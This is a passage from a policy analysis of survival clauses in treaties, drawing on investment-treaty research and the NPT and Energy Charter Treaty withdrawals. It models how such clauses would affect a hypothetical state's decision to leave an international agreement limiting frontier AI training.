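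Nearly all investment treaties have a survival clause, and the most common length is ten years. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020), a guide from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that 56% of the treaties UNCTAD had analysed have a ten-year clause and another 20% have a 15-year clause. In *Strategized Exit* (2024), the political scientist Shiyang Wu collected 473 treaties and found that almost every clause lasted 5, 10, 15 or 20 years.

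A state may also have to wait before it can leave. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024) examined 2,536 treaties and added together each one's initial term, notice period and survival period. A state that decided to leave the day after ratifying would still owe duties for six months to 51 years, depending on the treaty. In 35% of the treaties, a state can leave only during a set window, and the treaty renews automatically if the state misses it.

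By the end of 2025, at least 600 investment treaties had ended and 2,661 were still in force. The 600 include treaties that were replaced, expired or ended by consent, as well as those that a state left unilaterally. Of the nine that ended in 2025, three were replaced, two ended by consent, one expired and three ended because a state left unilaterally. Of the treaties that had ended without a replacement by the end of 2024, UNCTAD attributes 52% to consent, 43% to unilateral exit and 4% to expiry. Huikuri and Shim counted 176 unilateral exits between 1995 and 2021. India made 75 of them, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21, together more than two-thirds of the total.

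The parties can also cancel a survival clause if they all agree. *Breaking Free* (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the ideal way for a government to end an investment treaty. More than 20 EU states did this in 2020 for treaties among themselves, after the EU's highest court found the arbitration clause in one such treaty incompatible with EU law. The remaining parties to an AI agreement could likewise release W from its surviving duties as part of a later deal.

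### The Energy Charter Treaty

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but under the treaty's 20-year survival clause it owes duties to those who had invested before it left until the start of 2036. France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, and Britain and the European Union in 2025. Several of these governments objected that the treaty let fossil fuel companies sue them over climate policy. They left even though companies that had already invested could continue to sue into the 2040s.

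Rockhopper, a British oil company, sued Italy in 2017, after Italy had left the treaty. The company had acquired rights to an oil field off the Adriatic coast while Italy was still a party. Italy then banned drilling near its shores and refused the company a production licence in early 2016. In 2022 a tribunal awarded Rockhopper €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left.

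These states left the treaty despite facing twenty more years of liability. However, no other EU state followed Italy for almost eight years. The clause may have deterred some states, or they may have had little reason to leave until climate policy became more important to them.

### Exit as a bargaining move

Wu argues that a survival clause can even make exit more attractive. When a host country leaves, existing investors from the partner country keep their protection, but future ones get none. The host can therefore press its partner for a better treaty without driving away companies that have already invested. On this view, many of the 160 unilateral terminations in Wu's collection were meant to start a renegotiation.

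Indonesia and Singapore fit the argument fairly well. Singapore was Indonesia's largest foreign investor in 2014, with $5.83 billion in approved projects. Indonesian officials said they wanted new treaties rather than none, and that a partner who wanted protection to continue would have to negotiate. Singapore's prime minister stressed that investors needed the reassurance of a treaty, and the two countries signed a new one in 2018.

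The statistical evidence is much weaker, and it changed between drafts. In Wu's 2023 slides and January 2024 draft, the main variable is the length of the survival period. In the simplest calculation, each extra year raised the odds that a treaty ended by unilateral exit, rather than in some other way, by about 9%. Ten extra years would multiply the odds by about 2.5. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% range for one extra year runs from less than 1% to 19%.

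Wu also suggested that struggling economies use this tactic most, because they lack other leverage. In the slides, the effect of a longer clause disappears when the host's economy is growing by about 8% a year. But India, which left far more treaties than any other state, was growing at close to that rate when it left most of them.

In the latest public version, from February 2024, Wu tested the change in the host's position in a World Bank ranking of countries by ease of doing business, instead of the length of the clause. Moving up one place raised the odds of unilateral exit by about 7%. Wu links this effect in the abstract to clauses that pose a longer-term threat, but writes in the introduction that it is strongest when the clauses are short. The main regressions leave out the length of the clause, so they support neither statement.

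They also use only 121 to 138 observations, fewer than the 160 unilateral exits in the full collection. And they compare unilateral exit with other ways of ending or replacing a treaty rather than with staying in it, so they cannot show what keeps states in a treaty.

The comparison group, treaties that states ended by consent, is also unusual. About 95% of these treaties were between developed economies, and many of the endings followed the EU court ruling. In the 2023 slides, whether both states belonged to the EU made a very large difference to how a treaty ended. Wu lists EU membership as a control in the 2024 draft but leaves it out of the main regressions.

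The reasoning also has a problem. Wu acknowledges in the later draft that how long future investors go without protection depends on when the two states sign a new treaty, not on the length of the clause. A longer clause makes a new treaty less urgent for existing investors, because they stay protected for longer. Singapore's trade ministry reassured companies already in Indonesia that they had ten more years of cover.

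### Other reasons for the pattern

Even if states unilaterally end treaties with long clauses more often, the clauses may not be the cause. Huikuri and Shim found that capital-exporting democracies demand longer commitments from partners they trust less. On their main estimates, a fully democratic exporter obtains a commitment about 2.7 years longer from the least democratic partner than from the most democratic one. If less trusted governments are also more likely to withdraw, long clauses and withdrawals will occur together even when the clauses discourage withdrawal.

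Treaties with long commitments also tend to give governments less room to regulate, which is another reason for the host state to leave. In the published version, *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, Huikuri and Shim (2025) still argue that states choose exit terms to suit the partner and their own political uncertainty. Comparing long clauses with short ones therefore means comparing different kinds of relationship.

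Huikuri (2022), *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime*, compares leaving with staying. It follows 2,623 treaties year by year from 1962 to 2019 and measures how far the weaker state's economy has caught up with its partner's. Investor lawsuits, economic growth and a stronger legal system all did more to make the weaker state leave when it had narrowed the gap. For a treaty like the one South Africa ended with Germany in 2014, one more lawsuit raised the chance of exit or renegotiation by about 0.2 percentage points. When the gap had widened, another lawsuit had no detectable effect.

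These effects are small, and the interaction with bargaining power was statistically significant only for unilateral exits. But they suggest that many governments stay in treaties they dislike because leaving would harm them too much. By 2020, Argentina had faced 62 investor lawsuits but had not ended any of its bilateral treaties. Similarly, a state that used the years of restraint under an AI agreement to catch up with its rivals would find it easier to leave.

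Huikuri's method cannot isolate the effect of a survival clause, because it removes the influence of every treaty feature that stays the same over time, including the length of the clause.

For *Terminating to Renegotiate?*, Huikuri (2024) interviewed policymakers about the exits of Ecuador and Indonesia. Governments rarely left only to force new talks. They left when the political benefits at home made up for the damage to their reputation abroad, and new negotiations were more often a by-product. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa, for instance, had campaigned against protections for foreign companies. This counts against Wu's account, although a government could want both votes and a better treaty.

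### Whether the clauses deter anyone

States have unilaterally left investment treaties well over a hundred times, often with ten or more years of duties still to run. These exits prove that a survival clause cannot guarantee that a state will stay. They could also be read as evidence that such clauses do not deter withdrawal.

The recorded exits do not show how many other states the survival clause discouraged from leaving. Suppose 100 governments would leave if they owed nothing afterwards, and a ten-year clause persuades 40 of them to stay. The record would show 60 exits, just as it would if only 60 governments had ever wanted to leave and the clause had persuaded none of them to stay. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need similar treaties without a clause, and there are few of those.

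Huikuri and Shim counted 176 exits, about 7% of the treaties they examined. Survival clauses may have kept the number low, but it could also be low because most governments were content with their treaties or afraid of losing investment.

A better test would include treaties still in force and compare treaties whose survival clauses differ in length for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a change in one country's standard template. It would also have to account for governments that leave many treaties at once. India ended treaties with many partners in a short time and probably did not weigh the length of each clause separately.

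The evidence so far does not establish whether survival clauses deter states from leaving investment treaties, or how strongly. Drafters of an AI agreement have to ask instead how much the surviving duties would reduce the benefits of leaving.

### A simple model of the decision to leave

Suppose the agreement's duties cost W an amount *c* every year, and W values each year at *d* times the year before. If W leaves and owes nothing, it saves *c* a year for ever, which is worth *c*/(1 − *d*) to it today. Now add a survival clause under which duties making up a share *a* of the cost continue for *L* years. W saves the rest of the cost at once, and the surviving share only after *L* years. Its gain from leaving is

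[(1 − *a*)*c* + *a c d*^*L*] / (1 − *d*)

With *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the gain without a clause is 5. The table gives the gain with one.

| Survival period | Surviving duties are 20% of the cost | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.51 | 3.78 | 3.05 |
| 5 years | 4.33 | 3.32 | 2.31 |
| 10 years | 4.11 | 2.77 | 1.43 |
| 20 years | 4.01 | 2.53 | 1.05 |

W will leave if this gain exceeds the other harms of leaving, such as sanctions, lost chip purchases and a damaged reputation. If those harms total 3, W leaves when there is no survival clause. A ten-year clause keeps W in the agreement if the surviving duties make up 50% or 80% of the burden, but not if they make up 20%.

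The clause removes a fraction *a*(1 − *d*^*L*) of the gain, which can never exceed the surviving share, *a*. Deterrence therefore depends more on which duties survive than on how long they last. Starting from a 20% share and a ten-year period, doubling the period lowers W's gain by only 0.1, while raising the share to 50% lowers it by 1.34.

An impatient government gives a short clause more weight, because the surviving duties fall in the years it cares about most. A three-year clause has 88% of the effect of a permanent clause with the same duties at *d* = 0.5, and 49% at *d* = 0.8. A leader who thinks mainly about the next election might therefore take three years of inspections seriously.

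In an AI agreement, though, the surviving duties would probably be a small share of W's original burden, because the narrow inspection clause would leave W free to train larger models. If the cap on training accounted for four-fifths of that burden, the surviving duties could account for at most one-fifth.

That share would also shrink, because W will replace its chips and models within a few years. A mine or a power station may operate for decades. To include this in the model, let the cost of the surviving duties fall to a fraction *r* of its previous level each year. The gain from leaving becomes

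*c*/(1 − *d*) − *a c*[1 − (*d r*)^*L*] / (1 − *d r*)

Suppose *r* is 0.5, as it might be if W's total computing power doubled every year and the duties covered only its old chips. A ten-year clause that starts with 80% of the burden leaves W a gain from leaving of 3.67, compared with 1.43 when the covered assets last. If the clause starts with 20%, the gain is 4.67 over ten years and 4.69 over three. Adding years to such a clause would do almost nothing to keep W from leaving.

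All these figures assume that W obeys the surviving duties. If W expects to ignore them without being punished, the clause does not deter it from leaving.

### Why investment treaties are an imperfect guide

Rockhopper could sue Italy without waiting for the British government to act. Investment treaties let thousands of companies with money at stake start cases on their own. The duties in an AI agreement, however, would be owed to other governments, which have other interests to balance. The United States, for example, might overlook a refused inspection because it wanted W's help with something else. W would know this, so it would take the surviving duty less seriously than a host government takes a company's strong legal claim.

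The remedies differ as well. In an investment dispute, a tribunal can estimate what an oil field was worth and order the state to pay, and the company can ask courts in other countries to seize some of the state's commercial property. Under an AI agreement, a missed inspection would be hard to value in money, and even if the state paid, the remaining parties would still not know what was in the data centre.

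Drafters could use a deposit to make enforcement less dependent on governments, as private claimants do under investment treaties. Each party would place money with a neutral bank when it joined. If the neutral panel reported that a former member had refused inspectors, the bank would pay that state's deposit to the remaining parties, without any government having to decide whether to bring a case. For W, a deposit of $300 million would be a tenth of the value of its chips. The deposit might persuade a state that left for commercial reasons to let inspectors in, but it would hardly influence one that feared an attack.

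The other large difference is that W might leave an AI agreement because it believed another country was about to overtake it militarily. Governments have mostly left investment treaties to avoid lawsuits, regain control over regulation or please voters. If W feared a rival, security would be a further benefit of leaving, and the survival clause would not reduce it. If that benefit were worth 3 on the scale used above, W would gain 4.43 by leaving, even with the strongest ten-year clause in the table.

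Investment treaties also benefit a leaving state because they bind both sides equally, so its own companies abroad normally stay protected for the same period. One-sided inspections of W would give it nothing in return unless the agreement also provided something like reciprocal visits.

Leaving one investment treaty is also a smaller step than leaving the only agreement on frontier AI. Ecuador ended many of its investment treaties between 2008 and 2010 but kept the one with the United States then, although American investors had sued it. A government can first end a treaty with a less important partner and see what happens. W would have to end its commitments to all the other parties at once, which might deter it more than any survival clause.

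### Limiting the harm after exit

A survival clause can be worth having even if it never changes a state's decision to leave. Existing investors in Indonesia kept their protection, and Rockhopper could still take its claim to a tribunal. There is much better evidence that survival clauses soften the effects of withdrawal on investors than that they deter it, because the duties demonstrably continued after exit and investors relied on them.

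Survival clauses do not protect assets acquired after the exit. When India ended its treaties with many European countries, the head of the European Parliament's delegation for relations with India said in 2017 that the EU wanted new investors to have the same protection as existing ones. The remaining parties to an AI agreement would likewise want it to cover data centres that W built after withdrawing. The gap would matter more to them, because an uninspected data centre could be a risk to every other country, whereas a factory without treaty protection is a risk mainly to its owner.

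The surviving duties that best limit the harm from W's exit may do little to deter it. A duty deters W only if it would be a burden after withdrawal, but how well it limits harm depends on how much harm it prevents and whether W is likely to obey it. Keeping training records is so small a burden that it will not affect W's decision, but it could help the remaining parties for years. A surviving cap on training would burden W heavily and would protect the other parties well if W complied, but it is also the duty W would be most tempted to break.

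Softening a withdrawal can also help bridge a short absence. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's waiting and notice periods kept it in until 4 November 2020. The next president rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. A survival clause applies after a state has left, but it can similarly preserve some obligations until a later government rejoins. If W's next government returned after two years, verifiers who had kept their seals in place and their cameras running would not have to reconstruct what had happened to the declared chips.

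A survival clause could make exit easier, because the remaining parties may punish W less if they can still inspect its data centres. Suppose that, without a clause, W would gain 5 from leaving and the others would impose costs of 5.2. W would stay. A ten-year clause covering 20% of the burden reduces W's gain to 4.11. But if the inspections reassure the others so much that they would impose costs of only 4, W will leave, although it would have stayed without the clause.

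The parties can reduce this danger by agreeing on the consequences of exit during negotiations. They might stop selling advanced chips to any state that leaves, even if it admits inspectors, and provide spare parts and maintenance only to former members that comply. W would then lose access to advanced chips by leaving, and would also lose spare parts and maintenance if it shut the inspectors out.

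## When a survival clause makes it pay to leave early

A survival clause usually covers only what a state declares or trains while it is a party. Every data centre or model that State W adds as a member therefore increases the obligations it would still have after leaving. If State W doubts that it will stay, it may do better to leave before building anything more.

### How the clause moves the exit date

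Suppose W builds its three data centres in 2028, 2029 and 2030, one each year. For three years after W leaves, inspections of each site will cost it $60 million a year in disruption and lost secrecy. Membership is worth less to W each year, perhaps because W is learning to make its own chips. The figures are invented.

| Year | Value to W of staying that year | Later cost of inspecting the site built that year | Net gain from staying |
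|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $250 million | $180 million | $70 million |
| 2029 | $150 million | $180 million | −$30 million |
| 2030 | $50 million | $180 million | −$130 million |
| 2031 | −$50 million | $0 (no new site) | −$50 million |

Without a survival clause, W leaves on 1 January 2031, when membership stops being worth anything to it. With the clause, W leaves on 1 January 2029, when it has one declared site instead of three. It can then build the other two where inspectors have no right to go.

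Suppose another year of membership is worth *v* to W, and the assets W would add that year raise the burden of its surviving obligations by *s* a year for *L* years. W then gains by staying only while *v* is greater than *sL*, so a longer survival period can make it leave earlier. With five years of inspections, W would leave on 1 January 2028, before it had built anything.

This calculation weights all years equally. If W instead gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year before, as in the earlier exit model, it leaves on 1 January 2030, one year early instead of two.

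The calculation also assumes that W will leave eventually. Its existing sites will then face inspections whenever it leaves, so only new sites affect the timing. A state that might stay for good can avoid post-withdrawal inspections entirely by never leaving, and each site it builds adds to the inspections it would face if it left. The same clause can therefore prompt doubtful members to leave early while giving committed ones more reason to stay.

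### Other ways to owe less

W could also stay and postpone the new site. If a year's delay costs it $100 million, it gains $50 million in 2029 by remaining a party and building nothing, which is better than leaving or building. The other parties would probably welcome the delay.

They would be less pleased if W postponed a training run. W's chips can repeat the training of its covered model in about three and a half hours, so W could move a run planned for December 2030 to 2 January 2031. The new model would then fall outside any limits that apply only to covered models. Even a full year's delay might do W little harm, because algorithmic progress would by then let the same run produce a stronger model.

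If the clause covers only what W holds on the date of notice, W has a reason to give notice first and then build quickly. It remains a full party during the notice period and can still buy chips. At the fastest construction time in Finke's account, about four months, W could finish three more data centres one after another during 2030, and none would be on the list.

W might also give notice as a precaution. If it gave notice every 1 January and took it back every 31 December, it would on average be six months from the exit instead of twelve. It could use the threat to ask for better terms, much as states did in the strategic exits from investment treaties that Huikuri studied. Under the 2025 draft, giving notice would be a large sacrifice, because W would have to give up its large chip clusters during the twelve-month notice period. Under milder terms, W would lose almost nothing, and if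 several states did the same, nobody could tell whether a notice was routine or meant a real departure.

The clause gives W a further reason to hide a data centre while W is still a party, since leaving the site off the register saves $180 million in later inspections. States outside the agreement may delay joining for a similar reason. If a state finishes a large training run before it joins, the surviving limits do not cover the resulting model, even though they bind a founding member with an identical one.

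### North Korea's last day of notice

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice of withdrawal to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, a month after the IAEA demanded special inspections of two sites at its Yongbyon nuclear complex.

Quinones (2008), who took notes for the American side, describes the last two days of the New York talks in *VOA Note #13*. He writes that the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, stalled in the hope of last-minute concessions. The Americans wanted North Korea to agree to remain in the treaty. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two sides agreed that North Korea would "suspend" it, a word that another North Korean, Li Yong-ho, had suggested. The joint statement, which the peace agreement database PA-X reproduces, adds that North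 Korea would do so "as long as it considers necessary".

North Korea then claimed a status between member and former member. It argued through its state news agency, KCNA (2003), that this "unique status" required it to accept only enough inspection to keep the monitoring record unbroken, such as visits to replace tapes and batteries. The IAEA's governing bodies rejected this and declared the full inspection agreement binding, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003).

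In December 2002 North Korea cut the agency's seals and ordered its inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal in the *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003). Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) explain that North Korea reasoned it owed only one more day, because all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993.

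The dispute is over what it means to suspend a notice. If suspending it in effect took it back, North Korea had to start again and give three full months' notice. The 1994 Agreed Framework between North Korea and the United States supports this reading, since North Korea promised in it to remain a party to the treaty. But the United States had accepted the word "suspend" and a text that let North Korea decide how long the suspension would last. KCNA also quotes an American official as saying in December 1993 that the United States understood North Korea's unique status.

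Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, raised another possibility. The treaty's notice requirement is worded as a promise, not as a condition of leaving. A state that breaks the promise may therefore be out at once, and owe reparation only to states that can show the missing notice harmed them. Kirgis thought it arguable but not certain that North Korea's exit took effect only after three months.

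du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, report that most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. The three governments that act as the treaty's depositaries had issued no statement to that effect. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) still listed the country's status as an issue for that year's review conference. In May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy again said that the treaty did not bind it, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

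Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that the notice period exists to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal, and that North Korea's revived notice left it only one day. But the Council did little with the three months that most states thought it had. China and Russia blocked a critical statement, and on 9 April the Council's members only expressed concern. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, so the 89 days between the two possible exit dates made little practical difference.

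The case shows that a state can keep an unfinished withdrawal notice in reserve for more than nine years if nobody has agreed on what happens to the notice period. It does not show that North Korea planned this, and Li may only have been looking for a word that both sides could accept that day. The Nautilus Institute's *Dynamics of Non Proliferation in Korea* reports that an expert who had visited the country in May 1993 believed its leaders had not yet chosen between a full nuclear arsenal and a smaller option they could trade for concessions. Ten years later, du Preez and Potter still could not tell whether North Korea was bargaining or had decided that it needed the weapons. A survival clause played no part, because the country's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership in the treaty.

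### Russia's cut-off date

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994 but never ratified it. It had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally until ratification, as far as its own laws allowed. On 20 August 2009 it announced that it would not ratify, and provisional application ended 60 days later, on 19 October.

Voon and Mitchell explain in *Ending International Investment Agreements* that investments made during provisional application keep their protection for another 20 years, until 19 October 2029. By leaving when it did, Russia stopped adding to the investments it would have to protect.

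At the time, the former controlling shareholders of the oil company Yukos were suing Russia under the treaty. Leaving could not free Russia from their claims, which concerned earlier investments. On 30 November 2009, 102 days after Russia's notice, the tribunal ruled that it could hear the case. If Russia had waited for that ruling before giving notice, it would have had to protect investments made over another 102 days.

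The dates show that Russia did not leave because it had lost on this point. It may have expected to lose and wanted to prevent similar claims by later investors, or it may have disliked the treaty for other reasons. The treaty also allowed signatories to opt out of the 20-year duty, and Russia had not done so, so it probably had not planned carefully around the survival clause from the start.

In 2014 the tribunal awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion. A Dutch court overturned the awards in 2016 because it found that, under Russian law, a signature alone could not commit Russia to this kind of arbitration. An appeal court reinstated them in 2020. If an AI agreement also applies provisionally while parliaments debate it, the survival clause should specify whether a state that never ratifies is still bound by the surviving duties.

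### Remedies and what they cost

W has no reason to leave early if it will owe the same amount whenever it leaves. If the surviving duties cost it a flat $180 million, however many sites it has, W leaves on 1 January 2031, just as it would without a survival clause. The sample inspection clause partly works this way, since it allows 24 visits in total rather than a set number per site.

The survival period should also be the same for every former party. If it grew with each year of membership, states would again have a reason to leave early. But a state that leaves after one year would then be bound for as long as one that leaves after ten, which may deter states that want to try the agreement first. A flat inspection quota also means fewer visits per site in states with more sites. If W had nine sites instead of three, each would get one or two visits in the first year instead of four.

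The duties could attach to everything W holds on the date of notice, whether declared or not, including unfinished sites, chips on order and models still in training. W would then gain no legal advantage from hiding assets or leaving them off the register. But verifiers would still have to find undeclared assets, and W would have to reveal military sites just as it was leaving, so it might prefer to leave without notice. The duties also wouldn't cover work that W starts after the date of notice.

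To do that, the clause has to cover work begun before the exit date. It could apply to any data centre whose construction started before the exit, and to any model that W finishes training within six months afterwards. W could then no longer avoid the limits by moving a run from December to January, and would have to wait until July 2031.

W would dispute when a project began, so the test should be an event outsiders can see, such as the start of construction or the delivery of chips. The rule on models is harder to defend, because it restricts new work by a state that is no longer a party. The wider ban on releasing any model above 10²² FLOP during the survival period is a simpler solution for publication, since W gains nothing by delaying the training run.

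North Korea's manoeuvre is easy to rule out legally. The agreement can let a state revoke its notice but not suspend it, and require any later notice to run for the full twelve months. If W revoked its notice on 31 December 2030 and gave a new one on 1 July 2031, it could not leave before 1 July 2032.

On the last day of a crisis, this may lead a government that is close to changing its mind to let the withdrawal go ahead, because it would have to wait another year if the talks failed. North Korea might have refused to cancel its notice outright in 1993. The remaining parties could therefore be allowed to grant one pause of up to 90 days, during which W would keep all its duties. At least 60 days of notice should remain when the pause ends, so that W is never just one day from leaving.

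Drafters could also offer lighter duties to a state that leaves in an orderly way. W would qualify if it supplied a complete inventory, left the seals in place and built no undeclared sites during the notice period. If qualifying cut its inspections from three years to one, each new site would add only $60 million to the later cost, and W would leave on 1 January 2030 instead of a year earlier.

Investment law offers a partial precedent. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* describes a case in which the parties replaced an investment treaty with a trade agreement and gave investors only three years to bring claims under the old treaty. But those parties still had a treaty with each other, and W would not. W might cooperate for twelve months just to get rid of the inspectors sooner. The reward should therefore reduce visits only in the second and third years, because inspections of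 the old sites reveal most in the first.

### Who accepts strict terms

All these remedies make the agreement stricter for some state that has not yet signed it. Huikuri and Shim's study of more than 2,500 investment treaties offers some evidence on how governments negotiate such terms. Only 3% of the treaties let a state leave at any time, and about half allow exit at any point after an initial term. Some let a state leave only during a set window. Under the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, a government that misses the window is bound for another 20 years.

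Huikuri and Shim argue that the country whose companies invest abroad has more influence over the treaty's terms but faces a dilemma. It wants to constrain the host government, yet the treaty binds both countries equally. The investing country may later host foreign investment itself, and a new government there may want to regulate foreign companies more tightly.

The researchers argue that this dilemma explains why democratic investor countries make their longest commitments to the partners they trust least, chiefly autocracies and countries that protect property poorly. One official told them that "countries push for stricter clauses if they perceive partner as institutionally weak". Autocratic investor countries showed no such pattern, perhaps because they prefer to settle disputes directly with the other government. Commitments were also about three months shorter for each earlier lawsuit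 against either country.

The study provides much less evidence on whether strict terms keep states from signing. Exit terms can be measured only in treaties that exist, and fewer than one in five pairs of countries ever signed one. Huikuri and Shim estimated how likely each pair was to sign and corrected for it. The correction made no detectable difference to the length of commitments, but its margin of error was wide enough to hide a large effect. They also did not test how many governments declined to sign because the terms were too strict.

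In theory the effect could go either way. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that exit clauses are pervasive, and a common explanation is that states want insurance against an uncertain future. A government that cannot leave cleanly may not join, or may agree only to weak limits. Some democracies may also face legal obstacles. *Treaty Rigidity and Domestic Democracy* argues that democratic constitutions can be read to require an exit clause and a way to reform the treaty. A survival period of a few years would probably meet that requirement more easily than one of 20 years.

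The opposite argument is that a state gives up something valuable only if it believes the others will do the same, and strict exit terms make every state's promises more credible. Huikuri and Shim cite research suggesting that autocracies value investment treaties most because their own institutions do little to reassure investors. A government that its rivals distrust might similarly welcome a survival clause because the clause would make its promises more credible.

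Both arguments can apply to W at once. Suppose W gains 10 from the agreement if its main rival stays and loses 20 if the rival leaves and races ahead unobserved. W thinks the rival has a 40% chance of leaving. Without a survival clause, joining is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so W stays out. If inspections continued after the rival left and gave enough warning to cut the loss from 20 to 8, joining would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, before subtracting the burden of W's own surviving duties.

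If those duties would reduce W's payoff by 5, and W thinks it has a 30% chance of leaving, the expected loss is 1.5 and W joins. If W puts the chance at 70%, the expected loss is 3.5 and it stays out. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a survival clause attracts states that worry mainly about others leaving and deters those that expect to leave themselves.

That sorting would be useful in many treaties, but in an AI agreement the states most likely to leave may be the ones whose data centres the others most want to inspect. Investor countries could also insist on long commitments because host governments were competing for their money. A country that needs foreign chips is in a similar position to those host governments, but the United States and China are not. An agreement that needs both of them has to offer exit terms that the more reluctant one will accept.
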